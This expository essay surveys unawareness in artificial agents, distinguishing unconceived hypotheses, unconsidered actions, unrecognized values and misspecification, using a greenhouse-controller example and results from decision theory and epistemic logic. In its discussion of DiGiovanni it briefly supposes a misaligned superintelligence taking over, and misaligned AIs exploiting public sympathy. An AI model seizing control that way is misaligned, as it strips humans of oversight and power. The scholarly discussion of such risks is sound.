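# Kinds of unawareness in artificial agents, and which of them an agent can notice for itself

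## What an agent's model contains and what can be missing from it

An agent is unaware of something that bears on its decisions when its model has no way to represent it. The agent makes no judgement about how likely the missing thing is, because it is not among the possibilities the agent compares. *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) describes this as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. Logicians, computer scientists and economists have studied unawareness in people, firms and machines. It matters for any artificial agent that chooses by calculating with a model, since every such model leaves things out.

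### The parts of an agent

Savage (1972), in *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, divides a decision into states, acts and consequences. A state is a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. A consequence is anything that may happen to the person, and an act assigns a consequence to each state. In his example, a cook making an omelet has broken five good eggs into a bowl and has a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. The two states (the egg is good or rotten) and three acts give a table of six consequences, which the cook uses to weigh the risk of ruining five eggs against having to wash a saucer.

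An artificial agent on the same plan has a hypothesis space, which is the set of accounts of the world to which it gives probability. It has a list of actions. It also has an objective, which puts a number on each outcome; decision theorists call that number utility, and machine-learning researchers usually speak of reward. Two rules connect these parts. The agent learns by Bayes' rule, which gives the new probability of a hypothesis H after data D:

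P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / Σ P(D | H′) × P(H′)

Here P(H) is the probability before the data, and P(D | H) is the probability of seeing such data if H is true. The sum underneath runs over every hypothesis H′ in the agent's space, and over nothing else. The agent then chooses by expected value. For each action a it multiplies the utility of the outcome under each hypothesis by that hypothesis's probability, adds up the products, and takes the action with the largest total:

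EV(a) = Σ P(H) × U(a, H)

Savage showed that a person whose preferences satisfy his seven postulates behaves as though maximising a sum of this kind. The postulates require only that the person's choices be consistent with one another. Binmore (2017) points out in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that the probabilities need not be accurate.

### The greenhouse controller

Consider a program that runs a small greenhouse. Each month it can water or heat, and its objective is the number of healthy trays of seedlings. It has two hypotheses. Either each tray fails with probability 5%, or each tray fails with probability 10%, and in both cases the trays fail independently of one another. Suppose that it starts with 80% on the lower rate and 20% on the higher. Suppose also that these rates apply in a month of watering, while a month of heating loses three trays in forty either way. The expected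 number of healthy trays out of forty is then:

| Action | If the rate is 5% | If the rate is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Water | 38 | 36 |
| Heat | 37 | 37 |

Watering has an expected value of 0.8 × 38 + 0.2 × 36 = 37.6, which beats 37, so the controller waters.

That month, 12 of the 40 trays fail. The chance of exactly 12 failures is about 3 in 10,000 at the 10% rate and about 3 in 10 million at the 5% rate, a ratio of roughly 900 to 1. Bayes' rule raises the probability of the 10% rate from 20% to 99.6%. The expected value of watering drops to 36.0, and the controller switches to heating.

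The agent has done its arithmetic correctly, but it is now almost certain of a hypothesis under which the month it has just seen was extremely unlikely. Bayes' rule compares the hypotheses only with one another, so the 10% rate can end up with nearly all the probability because it fits the data less badly than the other hypothesis.

A gardener who looked over the controller's program would find several things missing. The seedlings may have a fungus, but the program does not represent fungus at all. This possibility is an unconceived hypothesis, an account of the world that the agent cannot state or has never considered. The controller could open the roof vent, but this is not among the options it compares, so opening the vent is an unconsidered action. The night lights disturb the neighbours, but the controller's objective counts only healthy trays. The neighbours' sleep is an unrecognized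 value, meaning that it matters to the objective the agent ought to have but is not represented in the one it uses.

The last gap is that the model leaves out the possibility of trays on a shared water line failing together. The controller knows what a water line is, since it opens and shuts one every day, but both of its hypotheses treat tray failures as independent. This is model misspecification, which means that the true process is not among those the model allows, whether or not the agent could describe it. A fungus would also put the true process outside the model, so the categories overlap and classifying a gap takes some care. The fungus, the water line, or both could have caused the twelve failures.

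### Uncertainty, unawareness and two sorts of check

The controller's doubt between 5% and 10% is ordinary uncertainty. It does not know which of several possibilities is true, but its model includes each one and gives it a probability, and more trays will help it decide between them. Unawareness means that the model omits a possibility, an action or a value, and so gives it no probability or weight. More trays will never raise the probability of a fungus, because the sum in Bayes' rule has no term for one. Schipper compares this with the economist Frank Knight's older distinction between risk and ambiguity. Under risk, the agent can put probabilities on all the relevant contingencies, and under ambiguity it can list them but has trouble putting probabilities on them, whereas an unaware agent cannot list them all.

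Being unaware of an event is different from giving it zero probability. *Recent developments in modeling unforeseen contingencies* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) illustrates the difference with an agent that can buy an umbrella, save its money, or invest in Haiti, and that thinks only about whether it will rain. The umbrella is worth 5 in rain and 6 in dry weather, and saving is worth 0 in rain and 8 in dry weather. The investment is worth 10, or −100 if there is a revolution. An agent that has never thought about revolutions may well value the investment at 10 in any weather and invest. Suppose someone then tells it that there might or might not be a revolution. This is true whatever happens, so it carries no information. An agent that had considered a revolution and given it zero probability would still invest. An agent that had never considered one might now give it a probability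 of, say, 5%, which lowers the investment's expected value to 4.5, less than the umbrella is worth in either weather.

Writers differ on when an agent counts as unaware of a contingency. Schipper describes an agent that cannot conceive of it. For Dekel and colleagues, it is enough that the agent does not think of it when choosing, even if it could have done so with more time. I think the looser definition suits artificial agents better, because a program can have the word "fungus" in storage and still never use it in a decision.

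An agent can also believe that its model is missing something without being able to say what. This is called awareness of unawareness. Dekel and colleagues report a way to recognise it in behaviour, proposed by the economist David Kreps. The agent first writes a plan that covers every contingency it can foresee. If it still prefers to keep more choices open than the plan provides for, it evidently expects something the plan does not cover. For example, a greenhouse controller with this trait might hold back a few trays each month as a reserve, without any particular disaster in mind.

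Two kinds of check can help show what is missing from an agent's model. An inside check is a test the agent can run with its own model, data and actions. For example, the controller could compare the twelve failures with the two to four its hypotheses led it to expect. An outside check brings in information from a source whose concepts, data or aims differ from the agent's, such as a gardener who recognises mould or a neighbour who complains about the lights.

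*Awareness* (Schipper 2014) gives an example in which two parties are each unaware of something the other knows. The owner of a firm worth $100 a share knows of a possible lawsuit that would lower the share price by $20. A buyer knows of a possible innovation that would raise it by $20. Neither has thought of the other's contingency, and each knows that the other is unaware of theirs. Either could make the other aware just by mentioning it, but may prefer to keep quiet in the hope of trading at a good price.

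### Where the subject came from

Savage saw that his theory, taken to its limit, has a person make one decision in a lifetime, a complete policy for every circumstance that could arise. He called this "utterly ridiculous" as a practical demand and proposed that people work in "small worlds", simplified problems that they treat as complete. *Making decisions in large worlds*, another paper by Binmore, distinguishes small worlds from large ones using two proverbs that Savage used. In a small world you can always look before you leap, but in a large world you cannot cross some bridges until you come to them.

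Even the seemingly definite outcomes in a small world leave out uncertainties that affect their value. In Savage's example, Mr Jones must choose between a sedan, a convertible and keeping his thousand dollars. The convertible is worth having only if he gets a long holiday in a warm place, and he would want neither car if someone in his family were about to fall ill. Savage admitted that he could give no general criteria for choosing a good small world, and thought that the choice might rest on judgement and experience.

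He did have a way to repair some omissions. If the cook is unsure whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet, the two states become four, one for each combination of egg and answer. If a spoiled omelet raises the question of what to eat instead, the list of acts can include "break into bowl, and in case of disaster have toast". Both repairs work well, but only if the cook has thought of the question. Later writers took up the case in which the cook has not.

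Computer scientists came to the study of unawareness from logic. In standard logics of knowledge and belief, an agent believes every logical truth and every consequence of what it already believes, which no person or machine can do. Fagin and Halpern (1985), in *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, offered several logics without this assumption, and in one of them an agent must be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. The full version, published in 1988, attaches to each state a list of the sentences the agent is aware of. The agent explicitly knows a sentence only if the sentence is on the list and true in every state the agent considers possible.

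Schipper argues that such a structure makes most sense as an outsider's description, because a buyer who saw the diagram of the share sale would immediately become aware of the lawsuit. The gardener's list of four gaps is also an outsider's description, because a controller that could read and understand it would become aware of the fungus and the vent.

Economists studying unawareness had contracts in mind. Real contracts tend to assign broad rights instead of prescribing an action for every event, and Dekel and colleagues connect this with unforeseen contingencies. Short contracts are attractive partly because people can anticipate the next year better than the next twenty. An agent that merely gave distant surprises zero probability would not have this reason to prefer them. In 1998 the same three economists also proved that standard models of knowledge cannot represent unawareness, and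 much of the later research is a search for richer models that can. *The Unawareness Bibliography*, updated in February 2025, lists papers on financial fraud, auctions, monetary policy and learning agents.

### Why a more capable agent still has a limited model

Savage counted 4,096 possible states for a dozen eggs, each of them rotten or sound. Forty trays that can each fail or survive have about 1.1 trillion. Every further yes-or-no feature doubles the number, so an agent that listed every state would need about a thousand times the memory to add ten features. Practical agents avoid the list by assuming some regularity. The greenhouse controller assumes that trays fail independently, so it needs only one number, the failure rate. Under that assumption, its model can't represent trays failing together because of the shared water line.

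Savage considered taking the largest world there is, the whole history of the universe, as the object of every decision. He objected that the idea is vague and that attempts to make it precise would probably spoil its generality. He also thought that even a picnic or a game of chess was far too big to plan completely.

Binmore agrees that experts would do better with more computing power, but argues that no amount is enough to explore a large world fully. An agent with limited computing power, he says, will examine events it thinks likely more closely than those it thinks barely possible. He remarks that nobody would blame Newton for failing to explore the possibility that velocities near the speed of light do not simply add. This argument draws on the history of science and is not a proof. It concerns human inquirers, but it applies to machines to the extent that they too must choose where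 to direct their effort. With only a faster processor, the greenhouse controller would reach its 99.6% sooner but still have the same two hypotheses.

A controller with a broad knowledge of horticulture would probably think of fungus and of the vent. But its owner would probably also trust it with larger decisions, such as what to grow and where to sell it, and its model would leave things out there too. Not all of these omissions would do harm. Dekel and colleagues describe a commuter who has a good estimate of how long each route to work takes. The commuter doesn't need to think of road works or ambulances, because thinking of them would not change the choice of route. Omitting the vent does matter, because a controller that thought of it might open it.

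## Sorting a gap: uncertainty, or one of four kinds of unawareness

The gardener who read the greenhouse controller's program found four gaps in it. Four questions are enough to sort such a gap. An outside observer has to ask them, because an agent that lacks the concept of fungus can't ask whether it has considered fungus.

1. Does the possibility have a place in the agent's model? For a hypothesis this means a probability, for an action a row among the options the agent compares, and for a value a term in the objective.
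2. If it has no place, would the agent grasp it at once after a hint, or does the agent lack the concept?
3. Which part of the model is incomplete: the hypotheses, the actions or the objective?
4. Does the model exclude the process that actually produces the agent's data?

When the model includes a possibility, the agent's doubt about it is ordinary uncertainty. This is true of the 10% failure rate, and it would be true of a 50% failure rate that the agent gave a probability of one in a million. An agent that gives a hypothesis a probability of zero is still aware of it, but Bayes' rule can never raise that probability, however many trays fail. If the hypothesis is true, the model excludes the true process even though the agent has thought of it. The question of whether the model includes the true process therefore needs an answer, whatever the answers to the other questions are.

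### Failing to recall and lacking the concept

Steele and Stefánsson, in *Beyond Uncertainty*, count an agent as aware of a possibility if it could factor that possibility into its present decision without gathering more evidence or reflecting further. An agent can lack this awareness for different reasons. Early industrialists did not consider that their factories might warm the planet, because the idea was beyond the science of their time. Someone choosing a career may weigh pay, hours and prestige but overlook health, even though the idea is familiar. Steele and Stefánsson call both cases limited awareness, and they think the line between them is far from sharp where decisions are concerned.

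The difference matters more to someone who has to repair the agent, because a reminder will fix a failure of recall, but a missing concept calls for teaching or new software. The observer can distinguish the two with a hint that names the possibility without giving any evidence for it, such as that the trays might or might not have a common cause of failure. Like the remark about a revolution in Dekel and colleagues' umbrella example, this is true whatever happens. If the agent immediately uses the possibility in its decision, it had the concept but had failed to bring it to mind. If it can do nothing with the hint until someone explains further, it lacked the concept.

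For a program like the controller, a hint is a new entry in the settings. The gardener might add "open vent" to the list of actions and see whether the controller can carry it out and estimate its result. For a language model, the hint can be a sentence in the instructions.

Many cases fall in between. Steele and Stefánsson describe a conservationist, loosely based on events in Australia in the 1920s, who must decide whether to release a moth that eats an invasive cactus, the prickly pear. She does not consider that the moth might also eat native plants and become a pest. She knows what moths, native plants and pests are, so one sentence would probably be enough to explain the possibility to her. A planet-wide greenhouse effect was also a new combination of concepts, but an industrialist in 1800 would have needed a long explanation. The electron was an entirely new concept. Observers do better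 to record how much explanation the agent needed than to record only a yes or no.

A hint can also change more than the gap it was meant to fill. In *Introspective Unawareness and Observable Choice*, Piermont (2017) imagines that Avril wants to hire her son Hal to write a program over the summer. The best programming language for the job depends on circumstances that neither of them knows yet. Hal has heard only of C++ and Java, and he would accept a contract to use whichever suits the circumstances. Avril knows that in one case Haskell would be better than Java. But if Hal heard about Haskell, he might conclude that there is a lot about programming he has never seen, expect to do better on a project of his own, and turn the job down. So Avril may have reason not to mention Haskell, even though the contract that includes it is better for both of them. An observer who gives an agent a hint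 should therefore look at all the agent's later choices, including those unrelated to the hint.

### The greenhouse gaps, one by one

The answers for the controller depend on details of its program. Suppose it has no variable for any living thing except seedlings and stores nothing about the neighbours. Suppose that once a year it opens the roof vent for a minute to check the motor and logs the drop in temperature. Suppose also that when the owner installed it, the controller compared a model in which trays on one water line fail together with a model in which they fail independently. The first model needed more memory than the controller had, so it kept the second, simpler one.

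| Gap | Place in the model | After a hint | Incomplete part | Does it put the true process outside the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fungus | None | Needs the concept | Hypotheses | Yes, if there is fungus |
| Roof vent | None | Usable at once | Actions | No |
| Neighbours' sleep | None | Needs the concept | Objective | No |
| Shared water line | None, after the controller dropped it | Nothing new to grasp | Hypotheses | Yes, if trays do fail together |

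The fungus is an unconceived hypothesis, and a reminder won't help because the controller has no concept of the fungus to recall. The vent is an unconsidered action of the forgetful sort. The controller can already work the motor and has a record of what happens to the temperature, but it has never compared opening the vent with watering or heating. The neighbours' sleep is an unrecognized value. A hint has to supply both a way to represent the neighbours and a reason to give them weight, because the controller could acquire the first without the second.

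The water line is a case of misspecification alone. The controller can describe joint failures and considered them at installation, but it left them out of its model to save memory. If it had never considered them, the gap would also count as an unconceived hypothesis, which a hint could supply. Two controllers with identical monthly calculations could therefore get different labels, so the gardener would have to look at how each model came about as well as what it contains.

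### Why the kinds overlap

Whether a model is misspecified depends on both the model and the world. An unconceived hypothesis, an unconsidered action and an unrecognized value are gaps in what the agent represents, so an observer can find them without knowing the conditions in the greenhouse. If the greenhouse has no fungus, the controller is still unaware of fungus, but that does not make its model misspecified.

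If a hypothesis the agent has not conceived is true, the agent's model is misspecified, but a misspecified model can also leave out something its user knows about. A physicist who calculates the fall of a stone without air resistance uses a model that excludes the true process, though she knows there is air. Engineers and statisticians routinely make such simplifications, often rightly.

When a model describes only part of the world, whether it excludes the true process depends on what it is supposed to predict, so an observer has to settle that first. Suppose a fungus kills each tray independently with a probability of 10%. The controller's 10% hypothesis gives exactly the right probabilities for the tray counts in a month of watering, so it is a correct model of those counts. But it doesn't include the fungus that makes the trays fail, and this omission will matter once the controller has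 to predict the effect of heating, because warmth may help a fungus spread.

Unconsidered actions and unrecognized values do not by themselves make a model misspecified. The controller could have accurate beliefs about watering and heating and still never consider the vent. Observations can show that a failure rate in its model is false, but they cannot show that its objective is false, because the objective does not describe how trays fail. Machine-learning researchers use "reward misspecification" to mean that a designer has written down the wrong objective. Here, that counts as a gap or an error in the agent's values, and "misspecification" on its own refers to the model of the world.

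A single missing concept can leave several gaps. Without the concept of fungus, the controller lacks both a hypothesis about the failures and an action, spraying fungicide. Similarly, the conservationist had not considered that the moth might become a pest, or that a targeted chemical might have served her with less risk. An observer should list such gaps separately, because filling one may not fill the other. A controller that learns about fungus from a textbook on plant disease may still have no sprayer among its options.

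Researchers have studied some of these gaps more than others in formal work. Steele and Stefánsson think their model is probably general enough to cover unawareness of options, but they leave open whether options need special rules. They take the agent's ends as given.

### Coarse awareness

An agent may know a category without knowing its members. *A partial-state space model of unawareness* (2024) develops a formal model in which an agent can be aware of a coarse description but unaware of the finer ones that fall under it. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini proved that standard models of knowledge rule out unawareness, but according to the paper, slightly weakening one axiom is enough to avoid this result.

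Suppose the owner adds a category called "disease" to the controller's model and gives it a probability of 5%. The model still has no categories for fungus or virus, but it is adequate for some decisions. For example, deciding whether to order more seeds requires only the number of trays a disease tends to kill.

For other decisions, the possibilities within a category matter. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, gives the example of "misaligned ASI (artificial superintelligence) takes over". Such an AI might turn everything within its reach into paperclips, or it might leave humans 1% of the reachable universe. One probability distribution gives these outcomes 0.8 and 0.2, and another reverses the numbers. DiGiovanni sees no good reason to prefer either distribution, though they lead to very different values for the category as a whole.

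The same weights can reverse a decision in the greenhouse. Suppose watering leaves 30 healthy trays with either disease, while heating leaves 20 if the disease is a fungus and 36 if it is a virus. If fungus has a weight of 0.8, heating leaves an expected 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 36 = 23.2 healthy trays, so the controller should water. If fungus has a weight of 0.2, heating leaves an expected 32.8, so it should heat. A controller whose model includes only "disease" cannot do this calculation. It has to use a single figure for heating a diseased greenhouse, and nothing in its model shows how much the choice of figure matters.

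Coarse awareness makes it harder to say whether the model has a place for something, because the model can have a place for a category but not for its members. The observer should ask at the level of detail where the best action changes. That level is "disease" for the seed order and "fungus" for heating.

### Adding a possibility and refining one

An agent's model can grow in two ways, which Steele and Stefánsson call expansion and refinement. In their example, a tenant who has heard that the rent might go up is deciding whether to keep renting or buy an apartment. Two options and two states (the rent rises, or it stays the same or falls) give four possibilities. The tenant then realises that the landlord might sell. This is inconsistent with both existing states, so the model expands to include a third, which raises the number of possibilities to six. Next the tenant hears that interest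 rates might rise, which matters only to a buyer. This refines the model by splitting each of the three buying possibilities in two, for a total of nine.

Steele and Stefánsson define the difference precisely by writing each possibility as a list of the basic facts that hold in it, such as "buy, rent higher". An expansion adds lists without making any of them longer. A refinement makes some lists longer, for example by turning "buy, rent higher" into "buy, rent higher, interest higher".

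For the greenhouse controller, learning that "disease" covers fungus and virus is a refinement. Learning that trays can stand on a north or a south bench is also a refinement, because it divides each old hypothesis into finer ones. Learning that trays can fail together is an expansion, because both of the controller's hypotheses treat failures as independent. When the controller refines its 5% hypothesis, it can divide that hypothesis's initial 80% probability among the finer versions. When it adds joint failure, it must take probability from the old hypotheses. If it gives joint failure 10% and keeps the old hypotheses in their ratio of four to one, they fall from 80% and 20% to 72% and 18%.

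A modeller can make every expansion look like a refinement by giving the agent a catch-all hypothesis, "none of the above", from the start. Joint failure then counts as a part of the catch-all that the agent can now describe. Steele and Stefánsson reject this as a general account of unawareness. To understand "all other ways the world might be", the agent would need some grasp of the full set of possibilities, which it lacks. Some agents also don't suspect that anything is missing, so giving them a catch-all misdescribes them. Steele and Stefánsson do accept that a catch-all suits an observer who knows more than the agent does.

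### How other writers divide the subject

The names for these gaps vary by discipline. Faulkner, Feduzi and Runde (2016) list "unforeseen contingencies", "unknowledge", the "small worlds problem", "state space uncertainty" and "bolts from the blue" as headings for similar ideas in economics, philosophy, decision theory and management.

In *Types of Uncertainty*, Bradley and Drechsler (2013) classify an agent's uncertainty along three dimensions. Its nature depends on whether the agent must judge what is possible (modal), what is the case (empirical) or what is desirable (normative). Its object is either the actual world or what would happen if things were different. Its severity ranges from certainty through mild and severe uncertainty to complete ignorance. For example, the next toss of a coin is mildly uncertain for someone who has tossed it 1,000 times and found it fair, but severely uncertain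 for someone who doesn't know the coin's bias.

| Bradley and Drechsler's type | What the agent is unsure about | Nearest equivalent for the controller |
|---|---|---|
| State uncertainty | Which state is actual | Ordinary uncertainty between 5% and 10% |
| State-space uncertainty | Which states are possible | At its most severe, an unconceived hypothesis such as fungus |
| Option uncertainty | What an action would lead to in each state | Ordinary uncertainty about the effect of heating |
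| Act-space uncertainty (a tentative entry) | Which acts are possible | Unconsidered action, such as opening the vent |
| Ethical uncertainty | What value to give each consequence | Doubt about how much a healthy tray is worth |

Two of these names could mislead a reader. "Option uncertainty" sounds like unawareness of an option, but it means that an agent is aware of the option and unsure what would result from it. "Ethical uncertainty" means that an agent is aware of a consequence but cannot put a precise value on it. The controller is not ethically uncertain about the neighbours' sleep, because its objective contains no term for sleep. The scheme does not cover misspecification, because it classifies the judgements an agent makes, not whether the agent's model matches the world.

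Bradley and Drechsler treat unawareness as a kind of uncertainty, the most severe case of modal uncertainty. They deny that one probability function over states can capture every kind of uncertainty without loss. An agent can often turn one kind into another, but they argue that this makes the uncertainty more severe. For example, the controller could add a state called "something else", which would turn its uncertainty about what is possible into uncertainty about what is actual. It would then have to estimate how many trays survive watering in that state, with no information to go on.

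### Whether the distinction from uncertainty is real

If unawareness is a separate condition, it should affect what an agent does, and Piermont looks for that effect in choices. Hal, the student from the earlier example, has to leave instructions today for his mother, who will buy him a new phone in six months. If he is unsure only about prices and technical details, he can write a contingent plan that specifies which phone to buy in each case. But if he suspects that there are phones he has never heard of, he can't be sure that any plan he writes will get him the best one, so he may prefer to pay to put off the choice.

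Piermont calls a plan acceptable if the agent knows today that, when the time comes, it will not know of anything it prefers to what the plan provides. He proves that a fully aware agent with a finite number of possible states always has an acceptable plan. It can describe everything it might learn, so it can say in advance what it would do, and it would pay nothing to wait. Without full awareness, an acceptable plan may not exist. His smallest example has two states. In one, the agent can choose x, worth 0 to it, or y, worth 1. In the other, it can also choose z, worth 2. An acceptable plan would have to prescribe z in the second state, but an agent that has never heard of z cannot include it in a plan. Piermont therefore argues that an agent that turns down every plan must be unaware of something and aware that it is.

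He also describes how to run the test without making the agent aware of the option it is missing. Asking about phone z would make Hal aware of it, so the experimenter lets the agent propose its own plan and name the price at which it would commit to it. The experimenter then draws a random sum of money. If the sum is at least as high as the price, the agent receives the sum and must follow the plan. Otherwise, the agent stays free to choose later. An agent does best by naming its true price, which is zero for a fully aware agent.

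Piermont shows that if an observer sees only how an agent ranks the items it knows, any consistent ranking fits both a fully aware agent and one that is unaware of something. This supports looking at delay instead. The delay test also improves on the sign of awareness of unawareness that Kreps proposed, because it specifies when a wish to keep choices open goes beyond what uncertainty can explain.

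The test detects only agents that suspect a gap. The greenhouse controller does not, so it would sign the plan "heat if more than six trays fail, otherwise water" without being paid, just as a controller with no gaps would. An agent can also fail the test when nothing is missing. In Piermont's example, the agent in the first state knows of every item that exists there, but does not know that its knowledge is complete. The proof also ignores the effort of writing a plan. An agent that had considered every kind of failure might still pay to wait because it could not work through every pattern of failed trays. So refusing every plan is good evidence of suspected unawareness only if the agent could easily have written a complete one.

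DiGiovanni supports the distinction by considering how agents discover new hypotheses. Suppose someone who favours campaigning for the welfare of digital minds thinks for the first time that public sympathy might make it easier for misaligned AIs to take over. To learn from this discovery by Bayes' rule, they would need to know how likely they were to think of such a worry, given each possible set of ideas they have not yet thought of. Those likelihoods are very hard to estimate, because people notice some kinds of hypotheses more readily than others, depending on their interests, their reading and their wish to act, and they do not know which way the resulting bias runs. This problem does not arise when an agent is uncertain between hypotheses it has already listed.

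He also draws a much stronger conclusion, that an impartial altruist, someone who gives moral weight to everyone affected however distant, should prefer one strategy to another only if it has the higher expected value under every reasonable way of filling in the details. He guesses that research on keeping AI systems under control could change the chance of AIs disempowering humans and settling space by anything from a fall of two percentage points to a rise of one. He made these figures up deliberately, because he thinks nobody has grounds for a narrower range. The research is then good on some estimates and bad on others, so he recommends suspending judgement. He does not extend this to everyday aims, where people can usually be precise enough that their choice doesn't depend on what they leave out. Choosing between watering and heating would normally be one of these everyday cases.

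Many of his critics wrote for *Cluelessness Critiques Week* (2026), which the EA Forum, an effective-altruism website, held in August to discuss his essays. Much of the criticism concerns what an agent should do about unawareness. Two entries, for example, argue against the rule that one strategy must win on every estimate. *Why I favor fallibilism over cluelessness* distinguishes the claim that someone has not reached a conclusion from the claim that nobody could form a reasonable judgement, however carefully they looked, and finds the second far too strong. A critic can accept these arguments and still think unawareness differs from uncertainty.

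Buhler (2026) raises a more direct difficulty for the distinction in *The Train to Arbitraryland*. He finds it unclear where an understanding fine enough to trust one's best guess gives way to one that is too coarse. If the controller's "disease" category covers two diseases, a single average might be good enough. If it covers two thousand, the average might not be, but there is no obvious number at which this changes. This is a good reason to treat coarse awareness as a matter of degree. It does not affect the extreme cases, where the agent has no category that the missing thing would fall under.

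### The objection from a universal prior

The most ambitious attempt to do without unconceived hypotheses goes back to Ray Solomonoff, an American mathematician who published it in 1964. Take a general-purpose computer and consider every program it could run. Give each program p a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length in bits, written 2^−|p|. The prior probability of a sequence of observations x is then the total weight of the programs whose output begins with x:

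M(x) = Σ 2^−|p|

A 10-bit program gets a weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program about one in a million, but no program gets zero. Every process that a computer could simulate, including a fungus or a blocked water line, has some program. If the true process is computable, the agent's predictions converge on the true probabilities. Over an endless sequence, the expected total of its squared errors stays below a finite limit, which is higher when the shortest program for that process is longer. It seems that such an agent has already conceived of everything computable, and that learning about a fungus only means updating a very small probability.

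No machine can calculate this prior, because that would require knowing which programs will eventually produce the observed sequence, and no general method can tell whether a running program will ever produce more output. A real agent can only approximate the sum by running some of the programs for a limited time. It might stop at programs of 20 bits, having run about two million of them. If the shortest program that simulates the fungus is longer than that, the agent gives the fungus no weight and is unaware of it again, for the same reason that the controller could not list every state of its trays. An agent that had the full prior would not be computable, so a world containing it would lie outside the agent's own hypotheses. This is an extreme case of an agent too small to contain the truth about its world.

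A defender can answer that the approximation would eventually reach the fungus, so the agent lacked only time. One of the critiques from the August event similarly treats unawareness in general as a computational constraint, in which the agent often has all the relevant facts but has not yet put them together. Chess is an example, since unlimited calculation would reveal every consequence of every move. A player who overlooks that a knight is pinned already knows the position and the rules, and a hint helps only because it saves some calculation. Chess programs also have ways to judge when they have searched long enough. Stockfish, one of the strongest, searches longer if its choice of best move has been changing.

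The idea has a precise form. Let v be the agent's current estimate of how much better one action is than another. Let R be the expected size of all further changes to that estimate, measured as the expected square of the total change. If the agent cannot predict the direction in which more thinking will move its estimate, a standard result called Cantelli's inequality limits the probability that unlimited thinking would reverse the ranking:

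P(reversal) ≤ R / (R + v²)

If heating leads watering by one tray and R is 0.25, the probability of a reversal is at most 20%. The agent can keep thinking until this limit is as low as it likes and then act.

This view fits failures of recall such as the water line, where the controller has the pieces in memory but lacks the capacity to use them. It fits a missing concept, such as the fungus, less well, because the agent can estimate R only from the revisions it has made so far and the ideas it can foresee having. If a controller builds its hypotheses from tray counts and valve timings, its estimates will soon settle and it will calculate a low probability of reversal while the fungus spreads. More time helps only if the agent can generate the missing concept, as an agent that works through every possible program can in principle.

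Neither argument applies to the other parts of the model. Solomonoff's prior covers observations and includes no actions or objective. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter later built a complete theoretical agent around it, called AIXI, in which the designer supplies the set of actions and the reward signal. If the designer doesn't connect the agent to the vent motor, the agent may predict very accurately what an open vent would do, but it will not compare opening the vent with watering. More thinking would not add a missing value to the objective either. A greenhouse controller with the full prior might predict the neighbours' letter of complaint word for word and still leave the night lights on, because its objective counts only healthy trays.

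## What an agent can learn about its gaps by reasoning alone

An agent with no new data and nobody to ask can still examine its own knowledge. It might realise that it does not know whether the greenhouse has a fungus, or suspect that trays can fail for reasons it has never heard of. Economists and logicians have studied which of these thoughts an agent can have if it makes no mistakes in reasoning. Most of their work starts from a model that treats knowledge as an operation on sets.

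### Knowledge as an operation on sets

Let S be the set of all possible states of the world. An event is a set of states, such as all those in which there is a fungus. The event ¬E ("not E") contains every state outside E, and the empty event ∅ contains no states. The knowledge operator K maps an event E to the event K(E), which contains the states in which the agent knows E. Since K(E) is itself an event, the agent can know things about its own knowledge. For example, K(¬K(E)) is the event that the agent knows that it does not know E.

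Suppose the greenhouse has four possible states:

| | Fungus | No fungus |
|---|---|---|
| Many trays fail | s1 | s2 |
| Few trays fail | s3 | s4 |

An agent that can count failed trays but cannot detect fungus can tell the rows apart but not the columns. In the usual version of the model, an agent knows an event if the event holds in every state the agent cannot rule out. In s1, this agent cannot rule out s1 or s2, so it knows that many trays failed. Let F = {s1, s3} be the event that there is a fungus. The agent does not know F in any state, so K(F) = ∅ and ¬K(F) = S. It always knows S, because S contains every state it cannot rule out. Therefore K(¬K(F)) = S, so the agent always knows that it does not know there is a fungus.

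This description fits an agent that wonders about fungus but not the greenhouse controller, which has no concept of fungus and so cannot wonder about it.

### The theorem of Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini

Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998), in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness*, proved that no choice of K solves the problem, given four mild-looking conditions. Let U(E) be the event that the agent is unaware of E. For events A and B, A ⊆ B means that every state in A is also in B, and A ∩ B is the set of states in both.

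- **Plausibility:** U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K(¬K(E)). An agent that is unaware of fungus does not know that there is a fungus, and does not know that it does not know.
- **KU-introspection:** K(U(E)) = ∅. An agent never knows that it is unaware of some particular thing.
- **AU-introspection:** U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)). An agent that is unaware of fungus is also unaware of being unaware of fungus.
- **Necessitation:** K(S) = S. In every state, the agent knows the trivial truth that one of the states in S holds.

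Together they give a one-line proof:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K(¬K(U(E))) = ¬K(S) = ∅

If an agent is unaware of fungus in some state, then by AU-introspection it is also unaware of U(F), the event that it is unaware of fungus. Plausibility, applied to U(F), implies that the agent does not know that it does not know U(F). By KU-introspection, K(U(F)) is empty, so ¬K(U(F)) is the whole of S. The agent therefore does not know S. But necessitation requires it to know S in every state, so there can be no state in which it is unaware of fungus. The same argument works for any event, so the agent is aware of everything.

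Schipper points out that the proof does not depend on how K is derived. It applies to any single state space in which knowledge satisfies necessitation. Standard definitions of belief also satisfy necessitation, including the one that counts an event as believed when its probability is at least, say, 95%. An observer can use a fixed list of states to describe what an agent is uncertain about, but cannot use the same list to describe what the agent is unaware of if the four conditions hold.

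Giving up necessitation does not help much. Dekel and colleagues also proved a version of their result that replaces it with monotonicity, which says that an agent who knows E knows everything E implies (if E ⊆ F, then K(E) ⊆ K(F)). The other three conditions still place U(E) inside ¬K(S). Every event implies S, so an agent that does not know S knows nothing. A controller that had never heard of fungus could not know how many trays had failed. Rathke (2023) argues in *On the state-space model of unawareness* that an agent with real unawareness violates necessitation, so necessitation cannot count against the model, and that a revised form of it leaves room for unawareness. Anyone who accepts this argument must still answer the monotonicity version.

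### Ways round the theorem

Part of the difficulty is that the model treats an event as nothing more than a set of states. "There is a fungus or there is not" and "many trays fail or few do" both hold in all four states, so the model treats them as the same event, even though the controller can think only the second. The theorem does not apply to Fagin and Halpern's logic because its list of the sentences an agent is aware of can include one of these without the other.

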